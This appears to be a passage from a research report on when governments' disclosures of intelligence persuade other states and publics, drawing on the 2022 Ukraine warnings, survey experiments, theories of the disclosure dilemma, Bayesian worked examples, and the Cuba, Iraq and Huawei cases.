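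In Britain, Ipsos (2022) asked how well the government, Boris Johnson and Biden were handling the crisis. On 22 February, none of the three was rated as doing a good job by more than 26 percent of the 1,018 respondents. All three ratings had risen 3 to 7 points since late January, when the disclosures were less frequent. But a worsening crisis often raises leaders' ratings regardless of what they publish.

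ECFR's respondents trusted NATO more than the United States to protect their interests if Russia invaded. In every country surveyed except Poland and Romania, more people thought Germany was in a better position than the United States to do this. But a person could doubt that Washington would defend Europe and still believe what it said about Russian troops. None of these surveys asked Europeans whether they believed American intelligence.

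The agencies gained little with the American public even after the invasion proved them right. In May 2022, researchers at the University of Texas had 1,000 Americans surveyed about their intelligence agencies. Slick, Busby and Nguyen report in *2022 Public Attitudes on US Intelligence* that 56 percent said the agencies played a vital role in protecting the country, compared with 60 percent a year earlier. The margin of error was above 3 points, so opinion may not have changed, but the results show no improvement. About eight in ten thought the agencies were good at learning hostile governments' plans, roughly the same share as in 2021.

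The party gap was much larger than any effect of the war. Seventy percent of Democrats called the agencies vital, compared with 51 percent of Republicans. In 2020, under a Republican president, the figures had been 66 percent for Democrats and 71 percent for Republicans. Slick and colleagues saw no sign that transparency efforts were affecting opinion. In *Public Attitudes on U.S. Intelligence (2023-2024)*, Busby, Nguyen and Slick (2026) report the same pattern in later surveys and describe support as strong and partisanship as increasingly entrenched.

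### Secret documents and unnamed officials

Psychologists have found a reason why a released secret might persuade people more than the same fact in a newspaper. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments about American foreign policy. In the first, people gave secret information more weight than public information when recommending which foreign political candidates to support. In the second, people read documents said to come from the State Department and the National Security Council, and rated them as higher quality when they were secret. In the third, people rated a National Security Council document more highly when told it was secret, and thought better of other people's decisions when those were based on secret information.

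The researchers call this a heuristic, a mental shortcut people use instead of checking. It often makes sense, since governments spend a lot of money collecting secrets. But it would have led people to the wrong answer about Iraqi weapons in 2003.

It is harder to say how the shortcut applies to the Ukraine releases. The experiments compared secret information with public information, but a declassified finding starts as one and becomes the other. People might still be impressed that it was once secret, or they might wonder why the government was suddenly willing to release it. Participants in the second and third experiments also had a document to judge, while the public had none for the film plot.

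Several of the releases came from anonymous officials, including the report on blood supplies and the forecast of an attack on 16 February. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports two survey experiments on this practice, which its author calls quasi-secrecy, the selective revelation of foreign policy secrets. Participants in nationally representative samples read messages about a government's covert action, some from anonymous officials and some from identified sources. The anonymous messages produced more support for the action. The author suggests that people took them as a hint that the operation was succeeding. The effect did not depend on participants' party.

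So anonymity may be less of a handicap than a sceptical reporter would expect. However, these experiments measured support for a covert action, whereas the unnamed officials of 2022 wanted people to believe a claim about another country. Supporters may accept an unnamed official's hint of success as good news but want to know who is making an alarming claim, such as that Russia is stockpiling blood.

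Myrick, in *Why So Secretive?*, tested whether Americans mind secrecy. In three survey experiments on covert operations, she kept the circumstances and outcome the same and varied whether the government had hidden its involvement from the public. Respondents weakly preferred openness but cared much more about whether the operation worked. If people judge disclosure in the same way, a government will get much more credit for being right than for being open. That would fit the Ukraine releases, whose reputation improved greatly after Russia invaded on 24 February.

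### When an accusation backfires

The most informative experiment for a government trying to win over other countries is about war crimes. Chaudoin and Lim (2025), in *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States*, surveyed 6,742 people in October 2024, about 1,700 each in Turkey, India, Indonesia and South Africa. They chose these countries because none is firmly aligned with the West or its adversaries, and none had joined the sanctions on Russia.

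Everyone first estimated the chance that Russia had broken the laws of war in the past five years. They also rated how far they trusted the United States and the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for war crimes. The researchers then split people at random into three groups:

- The control group read only that Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022.
- The second group also read that the United States had accused Russian leaders of committing war crimes during the invasion.
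- The third group read the same accusation, but from the ICC.

Finally, everyone rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that Russian leaders had committed war crimes, and said whether their own government should impose sanctions or send aid to Ukraine.

Across the whole sample, people who read the American accusation thought Russian guilt slightly less likely than the control group did, and were less supportive of sanctions. The ICC's accusation had almost no average effect on beliefs about guilt. But when Chaudoin and Lim divided people by their earlier answers, they found that the groups had reacted in opposite ways. In the table, "high" and "low" mean above and below the median in each person's own country, and the effects are in points on the 100-point scale.

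| Earlier belief in Russian guilt | Trust in the accuser | Effect of ICC accusation | Effect of US accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | +2.8 | −0.3 |
| Low | Low | −0.8 | −3.2 |
| High | High | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| High | Low | −3.0 | −4.4 |

The ICC raised average belief in Russia's guilt from about 62 to 65 among people who trusted the court and had doubted that Russia was guilty, and lowered it from about 77 to 74 among people who distrusted the court and had already thought Russia guilty. Neither change is statistically significant on its own by the usual standard, but the difference between the two is. The American accusation significantly lowered belief among people who distrusted the United States, whatever they had thought of Russia before.

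An accusation can make people think the accused is innocent, and the reasoning behind this is consistent, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one person thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Russia is guilty and another thinks there is an 80 percent chance. If both expect the accuser to be right eight times in ten, the accusation should raise their estimates to 50 and 94 percent. The first person's estimate rises more because the second already thought Russia was probably guilty.

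If they instead expect the accuser to be right only three times in ten, they should treat its accusation as a sign of innocence, and their estimates should fall to about 10 and 63 percent. This time the believer's estimate changes more. Backlash requires distrust strong enough that people expect the accuser to be wrong more often than right. If they thought it was right half the time, they would ignore it.

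Real people's views shifted far less than this, by 3 or 4 points at most. One reason may be that they read only a single sentence, more than two years into the war, when many of them must have already heard the accusation. A dramatic new disclosure might shift views further in either direction.

People with high trust in the United States were hardly affected, although the theory predicts that the doubters among them should have been persuaded. This may be partly because "high" only meant above the national median. In Turkey, average trust was 36 out of 100, so a Turk could be in the high-trust group without trusting the United States much. The ICC scored higher in all four countries, by 18 points in Turkey, 15 in Indonesia, 10 in South Africa and 5 in India.

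Indians gave the United States 68 out of 100, by far the highest score of the four. Public distrust of Washington therefore probably does not explain India's abstention in the March 2022 UN vote, though the survey came later.

The accusations also affected trust in the accusers. Trust in the United States fell by about 1.5 points among people who read its accusation, while trust in the ICC rose by about 1.8 points among those who read the ICC's. Chaudoin and Lim warn of a spiral in which each badly received accusation weakens the next, but this is an extrapolation, because the experiment measured only one round. They suggest that the ICC gained trust because people assume a court has weighed evidence before it speaks. If so, a government might also gain trust by showing how it reached its conclusions, though intelligence agencies are especially reluctant to do that.

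They advise governments such as the United States to pass accusations through international organizations. Some evidence from outside their experiment supports this. They cite a study of 49 countries by Mikulaschek and Parizek, which found that a UN General Assembly resolution against the invasion lowered approval of Russia's leaders where media coverage of the UN was one-sided, and had a weaker effect elsewhere. They also cite Mattingly and Sundquist's finding that Chinese attacks on the United States backfired with Indian respondents, so backlash is not limited to American messages.

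### Warnings about the future

None of these experiments tests a declassified warning about something that has not happened yet, and none concerns AI. The ICC and the United States accused Russia of crimes already committed, in a war that everyone knew about, whereas in December 2021 Washington was asking people to believe in an attack that was still weeks away. A forecast could be more or less credible than an accusation. People can soon see whether it was right, so a government that would be hurt by a mistake has a reason to be careful. But the accused can safely deny it until the predicted date, and a warning that prevents the attack may look false.

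*The causes and consequences of public misperceptions* (Justwan, Baumgaertner and Berejikian, 2026) reports the closest experiment to the alleged propaganda film. It surveyed Americans on the day of the invasion and again in February 2024, and randomly showed them false Russian justifications for the war and fact-checks by American political figures. Some of the false claims reduced support for sanctions and for military aid to Ukraine, and emotionally powerful claims were especially likely to influence opinion. A film of corpses and mourners might therefore have weakened support for Ukraine even among Americans, which makes the attempt to prevent it more reasonable. But the experiment tested fact-checks, not prebuttals.

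A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could show everyone the same satellite pictures of troops, give half of them a declassified claim about the plan for those troops, and vary whether the claim came from the United States, a neutral country or an international body. An AI version might pair a picture of a large data centre with a claim about what its owner was secretly training. Most people have an opinion about Russia, but few would have a firm one about the data centre, so if belief works as Chaudoin and Lim think, trust in the accuser would matter more in the AI version.

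### Trust in the United States since 2024

That trust seems to have fallen since Chaudoin and Lim did their fieldwork, just before the American presidential election of November 2024. As evidence, they cite the 2025 Democracy Perception Index, which is based on surveys in more than 100 countries. In 2025, China's net favourability (the share of people with a good opinion of a country minus the share with a bad one) was 19 points higher than that of the United States, and Russia's was only 4 points lower.

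Favourability is a loose guide to whether people would believe an intelligence claim. Many who dislike American foreign policy may still trust American satellite imagery, and Republicans in 2022 agreed with a forecast made by a president they disapproved of. But in the four countries, people who felt warmly towards the United States also tended to believe that it tells the truth when it criticizes others, with correlations between the trust measures above 0.7. If the same holds elsewhere, an American accusation would now reach more distrustful people, the group among whom the 2024 accusation backfired.

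## Theories of when disclosing intelligence persuades

A state that reveals intelligence to get other governments to act may expose its sources and methods, and so lose the means of getting more. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, the political scientists Carnegie and Carson call this the disclosure dilemma. Because of this dilemma, even a government that everyone trusts may hold back its best evidence.

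### The disclosure dilemma

Carnegie and Carson weigh an "incrimination benefit" against an "adaptation cost". The benefit is what a state gains, such as support for sanctions, by showing that a rival has broken a rule. The cost is the harm the state suffers when the rival works out how it was caught and adapts, which may mean switching to new codes, arresting an informant or hiding a facility from satellites.

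A government faces a dilemma about disclosing intelligence only if it has both a substantial amount to gain and a substantial amount to lose. It has little reason to publish evidence against a close ally, so it keeps quiet. It loses little by publishing if the target cannot respond. For example, a country may know that a satellite is watching its nuclear plant but lack the money to move the plant underground.

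Disclosing intelligence during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had a large benefit and a large cost. The photographs President Kennedy released showed that Moscow had broken a pledge not to put offensive weapons in the Americas, and they won him support at home and abroad. But the CIA complained in a memo the following March that "the Soviets will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". The United States later helped set up and pay for the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, but in the mid-1990s it refused to give the prosecutors its intelligence linking senior leaders to atrocities.

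Carnegie and Carson think that removing the sensitive details and publishing only the conclusion seldom works. Investigators often need the details that officials cut, and without them a claim from a government with a stake in the matter looks like "a simple assertion without evidence". Jones points out that even with such details removed, every declassified report still identifies a person or organization that the United States is spying on, which tells the target where to tighten security.

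A state could also show everything to a few close allies, but these are rarely the governments it most needs to persuade. Carnegie and Carson give the example of the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Washington might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a secret weapons program, but it would also need votes from countries such as Ghana and Estonia.

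Much of what happened over Ukraine fits this account, including the missing details that allies complained about and the use of commercial satellite pictures.

Carnegie and Carson expect a government in this position to usually say nothing, but the Biden administration released intelligence for twelve weeks. The benefit may plausibly have been unusually large, since a major war was coming and a warning is of little use once the war has started. Still, a theory that weighs benefits against harms without measuring either could explain almost any decision after the fact.

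The theory also attributes disbelief mainly to missing details and known bias. This poorly explains the doubts in Paris and Kyiv, which persisted despite evidence that did not require trusting Washington.

### An organization as a bank vault

Carnegie and Carson propose an alternative to publishing intelligence or staying silent. A state can give its evidence to an international organization that checks it, keeps the details secret and publishes only its conclusions.

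A government might share intelligence with a few officials at an international organization, who lock away any documents and restrict who may read them. The organization's experts then compare the intelligence with what they know from other sources. If the organization has inspectors, it can send them to the place the intelligence identified and publish what they find. Other countries then have evidence from the inspectors, and the original source stays hidden.

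This works only if the organization can keep secrets and has a reputation for neutrality. The secrecy doesn't have to be perfect. One person Carnegie and Carson interviewed admitted that members expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of the organization's systems. The protection was still useful because it kept out nearly everyone else.

*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson 2019) tested the idea with new data on intelligence given to the IAEA and an analysis of known cases of nuclear proliferation. It found that states shared more intelligence once the agency became better at protecting it, and that the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell.

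The increase in sharing is more convincing than the fall in undeclared facilities, because better protection should directly increase sharing. The fall could have other causes. The IAEA's main reforms came after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors were also gaining wider powers and the end of the Cold War had made it easier for Washington to build coalitions against violators.

Relying on other people's intelligence is also risky for the inspectors. After someone leaked a graph to the Associated Press, the Carnegie Endowment (2012), a think tank, warned that the IAEA's technical and political credibility would suffer if it did not vet such material rigorously and handle it carefully. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) sees risks for both the intelligence services and the inspectors, but considers intelligence sharing critical to verifying arms control agreements.

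Protected sharing also gives more influence to states with good intelligence services. These states choose what to hand over, and they will report a rival much more readily than a friend. Since nobody else knows what they have kept back, an organization could judge every file fairly and still form a biased view.

Carnegie and Carson apply the same reasoning to commercial secrets. In a dispute with the European Union over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to reveal what its shipyards paid for their inputs, saying that disclosure would help competitors. The EU could not tell whether South Korea was protecting a trade secret or hiding a subsidy. A trusted third party could have looked at the figures and settled the matter without publishing them.

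No organization played this role before the invasion of Ukraine. NATO came closest, because Avril Haines could brief its members on intelligence that she would not have published. But NATO was not neutral towards Russia, and it had no inspectors to send to Russian bases. Even a neutral body would mostly have confirmed the troop numbers, which few governments disputed, because inspectors can find physical evidence, such as a hidden centrifuge, but not a government's intentions. It might also be harder for inspectors to establish the purpose of a covert AI program than to locate its data centre.

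### When publicity weakens a rule

A state may also keep quiet for reasons unrelated to its sources. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that exposing one violation can lead to others. Scholars had mostly assumed that exposure strengthens rules, because it gets the violator punished and reassures everyone else that violators are caught.

They describe two ways in which revealing violations can instead encourage more of them. Under what they call the pessimism mechanism, a government learns that many others are breaking a rule and concludes that it would face little disgrace for doing the same. Researchers have found something similar among taxpayers. Under the threat mechanism, a government learns that a neighbour is building a nuclear weapon and decides it needs one too.

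One formal model has a possible violator, a neighbour, and an enforcer with better intelligence than the neighbour. If the enforcer can make the violator stop, it should publicize the violation, because the neighbour will see that the danger has passed. If it cannot, it should publicize the violation when the neighbour is unlikely to copy it, and hide it otherwise.

A hypothetical example shows how hiding can work and why it may stop working. Suppose a neighbour gains 2 points by obeying the rule if the other state is honest, but loses 4 if the other state is secretly arming. The neighbour should obey as long as it thinks the chance of cheating is below one in three.

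Now suppose that 20 out of 100 such states cheat. The enforcer publicizes the 10 cases it can stop and hides the other 10. If a neighbour hears nothing about a state, the chance that the state is cheating is 10 in 90, or 11 percent, so the neighbour obeys. If the enforcer exposed one of the hidden cases, the neighbour would arm. But if 60 out of 100 states cheat and the enforcer again hides half the cases, 30 of the 70 unexposed states are cheating. The chance is then 43 percent, and the neighbour arms on suspicion alone. An enforcer's silence cannot fully reassure others once they know that it hides violations.

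Carnegie and Carson checked the model against 13 secret nuclear programs, using declassified American documents. By their count, the United States hid five (Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and, before 1990, Iraq) and publicized the other eight, as the model predicts.

Their main example of hiding intelligence is Israel's nuclear program. By 1969, American officials had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and would not give it up. They feared that Egypt and Syria would ask for Soviet nuclear protection, and that countries as far away as India, Japan and Sweden might reconsider whether to build nuclear weapons. That September, President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir agreed to keep the program secret. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had written that summer that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself".

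The Americans treated South Korea differently because they thought they could stop it from building a bomb. In 1975 they learned that it was working towards one. They threatened its $225 million a year in military aid and made loans for its nuclear industry depend on its joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while officials leaked the story to newspapers. South Korea suspended the program in December 1976. With Brazil, Washington expected pressure to fail but thought a nuclear race with Argentina unlikely, so it went public. The pressure annoyed Brazil and Argentina so much that they began to cooperate on nuclear technology.

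The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems because Carnegie and Carson themselves judged what American officials had believed in each case and counted private messages to other governments as publicity. By that definition, Biden was already publicizing Russia's plans when he discussed them with four European leaders in Rome.

Carnegie and Carson also use Pakistan as an example in both of their theories. *Secrets in Global Governance* uses American silence about Pakistan's nuclear program in 1978 to illustrate the fear of exposing sensitive information, and *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* counts Pakistan as a case of hiding a violation to stop others from copying it. Officials may have had both worries, but the silence alone cannot show which one mattered. Carnegie and Carson concede that the case has more than one sufficient explanation.

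Ukraine is an easy case for the model because none of the reasons for hiding a violation was really present. Governments that learned of Russia's plan could strengthen their own armies or help Ukraine without breaking the rule against conquering neighbours, whereas a state that answers a neighbour's nuclear weapons by building its own breaks the rule against proliferation. Washington also could not have hidden the violation for long, since an invasion is impossible to miss. Under the model, these conditions favour publicity, and the Americans chose it.

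A pessimistic view of the releases is a little harder to rule out. They showed that the United States could see a war of conquest coming and would not fight to stop it, which might have encouraged a government that wanted to seize its neighbour's territory. But that government would have learned the same thing from the invasion itself.

### Coercive disclosure

Carnegie and Carson focus mainly on what other countries do with disclosed intelligence. Riemer and Sobelman, two veterans of Israeli military intelligence, focus more on the adversary. They use the term "coercive disclosure" for publishing intelligence to force an adversary to change its plans.

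Publishing intelligence can act as an "informational threat". It shows the adversary that someone has seen its plans and may attack next. It also starts a hunt for the leak, which can damage trust inside a secretive organization. Because other governments and the public hear it too, the adversary cannot dismiss it as easily as a private warning.

Riemer and Sobelman's main case is Israel's campaign to stop Hezbollah, the armed group backed by Iran, from making precision-guided missiles in Lebanon. The campaign began in 2017, when the head of Israeli military intelligence said in a lecture that Iran was setting up weapons factories there. Reports of a possible Israeli strike followed, and that September the chief of staff said Lebanon held no precision weapons that threatened Israel's strategic assets. Riemer and Sobelman take the remark as a sign that the project may have stalled.

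By early 2018 Hezbollah's missile project was back in the news. That September, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu showed the UN General Assembly a map of three secret missile sites in Beirut. A senior Israeli intelligence official said that Hezbollah evacuated them within days. Hezbollah then had to find new sites, but it continued the project. The Israeli research institute INSS's article *First an Inch, then a Mile* describes such disclosures as "consuming" a facility, much as a bomb would. The account of the evacuation comes from the side that ran the campaign, but it describes a specific event at known places. No one can offer an account that specific for the plots that Russia supposedly abandoned in 2022.

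Turkey used disclosure against Saudi Arabia after Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the kingdom's Istanbul consulate in October 2018. According to Riemer and Sobelman, the campaign was also directed at the United States. In November, President Recep Tayyip Erdogan confirmed that recordings related to the killing existed and said Saudi, American, German, French and British officials had listened to them. Riemer and Sobelman note that Turkey never published the audio. CNN printed parts of a translated transcript that December, but CNN's source was not Turkish.

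Turkey let a few governments hear the raw evidence, while the public learned only that it existed. This made Erdogan's claim hard to dismiss, since several of those governments had no wish to quarrel with Saudi Arabia and could have contradicted him. The Saudi government, which had at first denied that Khashoggi died in the consulate, changed its story, but Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman kept his position.

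The two cases suggest that disclosure is better at disrupting an operation than at making an adversary give up its aim. Riemer and Sobelman write that disclosure may fail, or only partly succeed, if the adversary is determined or can withstand public and international pressure. They think it works best alongside credible threats and military force, though they admit the conditions for success are not fully clear. In Syria, Israel published the names and photographs of Hezbollah operatives while also bombing military equipment.

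Repeated disclosure can even weaken deterrence if it isn't backed by force. *First an Inch, then a Mile* warns that an adversary may come to see publication as a substitute for action and conclude that it is safe. In the article's contrasting example, Israel publicly blamed Bahaa Abu al-Atta, a commander of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, for rocket fire in April 2019 and killed him that November, which gave the next person Israel named good reason to take the accusation seriously.

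The results of disclosing intelligence can also be hard to control. Riemer and Podeh (2026), in *The effectiveness of coercive intelligence disclosure*, studied Israel's campaign in the early 1960s against German scientists working on Egypt's missile program. They conclude that such campaigns may achieve less than intended, have effects far beyond their aims, or damage the government that started them.

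Judged by these conditions, the American and British releases were unlikely to stop Putin, who was determined and faced no threat of force. An army massed on a border also depends less on secrecy than a hidden missile workshop does, because it can still invade after someone publishes photographs of it.

Under this theory, the releases had a better chance of disrupting the covert plots, which did depend on secrecy. Riemer argues that the releases also hindered Russia's effort to "put the Ukrainians to sleep" before the attack. That may be true of some Ukrainian officers. But Ukraine's president was also telling people to stay calm, so any complacency was not entirely Russia's doing.

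### How far a warning should move a doubter

Bayes' rule, the correct way in probability theory to update a belief on new evidence, can be used to calculate how much a sceptical government should change its mind when it hears a warning. None of the theories above provides a way to do this. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody measured them in 2021.

Suppose a doubter thinks there is a 10 percent chance of an invasion. The doubter also expects Washington to warn of an invasion in 90 percent of cases where one is coming and in 30 percent of cases where one is not. The table shows 100 such crises, and adds a more careful government that gives a false warning in only 5 percent of cases where no invasion is coming.

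| Out of 100 crises | False alarms in 30% of cases | False alarms in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion coming, and a warning | 9 | 9 |
| No invasion coming, but a warning | 27 | 4.5 |
| All warnings | 36 | 13.5 |
| Chance that a warning is right | 25% | 67% |

The same warning from the same kind of official should move the doubter's estimate to 25 percent in one case and 67 percent in the other. The warner detects real invasions equally well in both cases, and only its record of false alarms differs. The memory of Iraq hurt credibility by reminding audiences of a past false alarm. A vetting body of the kind Carnegie and Carson describe could move its audience from the left column towards the right by screening out bad claims.

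The calculation is quicker with odds. The doubter begins with odds of 1 to 9. A warning that is three times as likely when an invasion is coming as when one is not (90 percent against 30 percent) multiplies those odds by three, giving 1 to 3, or a probability of 25 percent. This multiplier is called the likelihood ratio. A ratio below one lowers belief, as in the backlash seen in the survey experiment on American accusations.

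Satellite pictures of troops are accurate but not very informative in this example, because a leader who is bluffing also needs real tanks near the border. Suppose the pictures are 1.5 times as likely under an invasion as under a bluff. They then raise the doubter's estimate of the chance of invasion from 25 percent to only 33 percent. Without the warning, they would have raised it from 10 percent to 14. Raising it from 25 percent to 75 would take evidence nine times as likely under an invasion. Proof that Russia was moving supplies of fresh blood to the front might have come closer to that than another photograph of tanks.

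An official's initial estimate matters as much as the evidence. One who put the chance of an invasion at 50 percent, as the more worried British and Baltic officials may have done, would raise it to 75 percent on hearing the same warning that left the doubter at 25 percent. The two could agree completely about how reliable the Americans were and still reach very different estimates.

People become less likely to believe an invasion is coming when the date named in a warning passes without one. Suppose a doubter who has heard the warning puts the chance of an invasion at 25 percent and thinks half of all real invasions would have started by the named date. If nothing has happened by then, the chance falls to about 14 percent, undoing most of the warning's effect.

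A warner's silence is also evidence. If the warner speaks up before 90 percent of real invasions, hearing nothing should lower the doubter's estimate of the chance of an invasion from 10 percent to under 2 percent. Frequent disclosure therefore has a hidden drawback, because allies may come to treat silence as reassurance when the warner is really protecting a source.

### When a doubter should prepare

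A government can have good reason to prepare for an invasion it doesn't expect. Suppose preparing uses 1 unit of resources and saves 5 if the invasion comes. Preparing is then worthwhile if the chance of invasion is above 20 percent, because a fifth of 5 is 1. At a 25 percent chance, it saves 1.25 units on average, but at 10 percent it saves only 0.5.

The warning in the example is therefore useful even though the doubter still thinks there will probably be no war, because it raises the doubter's estimate above the threshold at which planning is worthwhile. NATO's sceptics responded in roughly this way when they agreed to plan sanctions without accepting the American forecast. The missed date would have lowered the estimate to 14 percent, which is below the threshold. But governments would still have the plans they had already drawn up, which is a reason to ask for them early.

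The threshold depends on what the preparation costs. If mobilizing an army costs 4 units and saves 5 if Russia invades, it is worthwhile only when the probability of invasion is above 80 percent. Even the worried official, who puts the probability at 75 percent, should not mobilize yet. Zelensky was considering costly steps like this, while the French and German governments were being asked mainly for staff work. He therefore needed much stronger evidence than they did, although his country was in the most danger.

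### What the arithmetic leaves out

The example treats the false-alarm rate as a fixed number that the doubter knows, but allies had to guess it, and it probably varies with what the warner wants. A government that hopes to unite its allies or win support for sanctions may issue a warning on weaker evidence, so its average record could make it look more reliable than it is in that case. Its record can also make it look less reliable than it is. American and British agencies had changed their procedures since 2003, so an ally who judged them by their record on Iraq may have been using an outdated rate.

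Multiplying the odds again for each new warning is valid only if the warnings are independent. If Britain repeats an American claim after reading the same intercepts, its agreement adds little evidence. A doubter who counted it as a second full warning would wrongly go from 25 percent to 50. Agreement among sceptics also adds little when they rely on one another's judgment, as Paris and Kyiv did.

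Most importantly, the example leaves out the adversary, who also hears the warning and may change plans because of it. Preparation can also change the odds of an attack. If planning sanctions makes an attack less likely, it is worth doing even when belief in the warning is weaker than the example suggests is necessary. Mobilization may not be worth doing even when the threat is probably real, if it gives the enemy a pretext, as Zelensky feared.

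## Other disclosures about weapons, technology and AI

The arithmetic suggests that a disclosure should work best when other governments can check it and can act on it without giving up much. One invasion is a poor test of that, but other disclosures provide a rough one if we ask the same questions about each: what the government showed, whether anyone else could check it, who it asked to act, what it asked them to do, and whether they did it.

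### Cuba and Iraq at the Security Council

On 25 October 1962 Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, displayed large aerial photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba to the Security Council. His Soviet counterpart, Valerian Zorin, had just refused to say whether the missiles were there. Stevenson was an imperfect messenger because in April 1961, around the Bay of Pigs invasion, he had shown the UN a photograph of a bomber that supposedly belonged to Cuban defectors. The CIA had painted the plane to look Cuban and had not told him.

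Few governments could check the 1962 pictures of Cuba for themselves, and untrained viewers see mostly trees and trailers in them. But the pictures showed large objects at specific places. If those places had been empty, Moscow could have humiliated Washington by inviting neutral inspectors to visit, but it made no such offer.

Stevenson's display probably gets too much credit. Two days earlier, the Organization of American States had endorsed a naval blockade of Cuba with no votes against, and this was the endorsement Washington most needed. Kennedy had also sent envoys to brief the leaders of Britain, France and West Germany. When Nikita Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to remove the missiles, he was facing the blockade and a possible invasion, and Kennedy had privately promised to take American missiles out of Turkey.

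The photographs were also fairly safe to release. Harrington points out that the Soviets already knew what the U-2 spy plane could do, and that the Americans kept quiet about Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for them and the British. The display did not give Penkovsky away. The Soviet Union had arrested him three days before Stevenson spoke, and it executed him in 1963.

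In his presentation on Iraq on 5 February 2003, Colin Powell played recordings of intercepted conversations and showed satellite pictures and drawings of trucks that supposedly carried laboratories for making germ weapons. The drawings relied heavily on the account of an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who later admitted that he had made it up.

Outsiders could check the American claims this time, because UN inspectors were working in Iraq. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, told the Council on 14 February that the activity in one set of Powell's pictures could just as easily have been routine. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, reported no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program. On 17 March the United States, Britain and Spain gave up on a Council vote to authorize war. About 30 governments still let the United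 States name them as supporters of the invasion, and a few sent troops.

The public also saw less doubt than existed inside the government. In October 2002 the American agencies completed a classified estimate in which the State Department's analysts disputed the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. The version they published that month left out many of the hedges and the names of the agencies that disagreed. The Senate Intelligence Committee criticized these omissions in 2004. A government can mislead people by choosing which parts of an estimate to release, even if it invents nothing.

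Independent checks help a government's case only when its claims are correct. In 2003, the findings of UN inspectors weakened the American case that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and some allies still had Iraq in mind when they heard the warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine.

### Huawei

The American campaign against Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, is the closest older parallel to a warning about AI. From 2018 American officials pressed allies to keep the company out of their 5G mobile networks, which operators were about to build. Excluding Huawei would be expensive, because its equipment was good and relatively cheap, and many European operators already had it in their older networks. American officials feared espionage or sabotage on Beijing's orders, which might come years later or never.

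For a long time, the Americans relied more on argument than on evidence in their case against Huawei. A public Chinese law from 2017 obliges organizations to support the state's intelligence work. A 5G network runs on software that the supplier keeps updating, so equipment that passes an inspection could become dangerous after a later update. Both points were reasonable, but neither was evidence that Huawei had spied through its equipment. Arne Schönbohm, then the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency, told Der Spiegel in December 2018 that a ban would need proof and that he had seen none.

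At the end of 2019, officials privately gave Britain and Germany more specific intelligence that Huawei could secretly get into mobile networks through the access points that operators provide for police wiretaps. Robert O'Brien, the national security adviser, made the claim publicly in the Wall Street Journal the following February. Huawei denied it, and the public got no technical details. Even if true, the claim did not establish whether Huawei had ever used this access.

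Britain could check more about Huawei than any other ally could. Since 2010 the company had paid for a centre in Oxfordshire where security-cleared staff examined its products under the supervision of British officials. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering, and said it could give only limited assurance about the risks. GCHQ's cybersecurity arm did not think the Chinese state had introduced the defects, but inspecting the code could not show what Beijing might order the company to do in the future.

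Australia barred Huawei from its 5G networks in August 2018, before the American push abroad was fully under way. Its own signals intelligence agency had tried to design safeguards and decided that none would be good enough. Like the British and the Baltic states at NATO in 2021, the Australians reached their conclusion without American persuasion.

In January 2020, after hearing the American case, the British government decided that Huawei could supply up to 35 percent of the less sensitive parts of the 5G network. Six months later it reversed the decision and told operators to buy no Huawei 5G equipment after 2020 and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Ministers expected a total delay of two to three years and a cost of up to £2 billion.

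In May 2020 the United States had restricted chipmakers worldwide from using American technology to make Huawei's designs, and British experts concluded that they could no longer vouch for the parts Huawei would use instead. Britain's official reason was the sanctions, though pressure from Conservative members of parliament and anger over Hong Kong probably mattered too. The sanctions worked whether or not anyone believed the intelligence, because they made Huawei a worse supplier.

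Germany took longer to act against Huawei. In March 2019 the American ambassador, Richard Grenell, warned Berlin that the United States might share less intelligence with it if Huawei helped build its 5G network. The German government did not reach an agreement with its network operators until July 2024. The operators promised to remove Chinese components from the core of the 5G network by the end of 2026, and to replace the Chinese software that manages the antennas by the end of 2029. Grenell's threat alone did not produce the agreement, since five years had passed and Germany had meanwhile learned from its reliance on Russian gas how dangerous depending on a hostile supplier can be.

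Some governments may have believed the warning but not cared. Mahathir Mohamad, then Malaysia's prime minister, said in 2019 that there might be some spying, but that Malaysia had little to spy on and would use Huawei's technology as much as it could. He had weighed the risk against the price and preferred the equipment, so better evidence would not have changed his mind.

President Trump weakened the American case in May 2019 by suggesting that Huawei might become part of a trade deal with China, which made it harder to believe that Washington considered the company a grave security threat. Congress was more convincing. It provided $1.9 billion in 2020 to help small American operators replace their Chinese equipment, and about $3 billion more in 2024. Allies could take this spending as proof that Washington believed its own warnings, though most of the money came after the main European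 decisions.

### A balloon, an army and a tremor

The US disclosures about the Chinese balloon of February 2023 were easier to believe because people in Montana could see it from the ground. The Pentagon announced on 2 February that it was tracking a surveillance balloon, and a fighter shot it down off South Carolina two days later. China admitted the balloon was Chinese but called it a weather airship that had blown off course. The State Department then said that pictures from U-2 aircraft showed antennas suited to collecting communications, and that China had flown such balloons over more than 40 countries. Officials briefed about 150 foreign diplomats in Washington.

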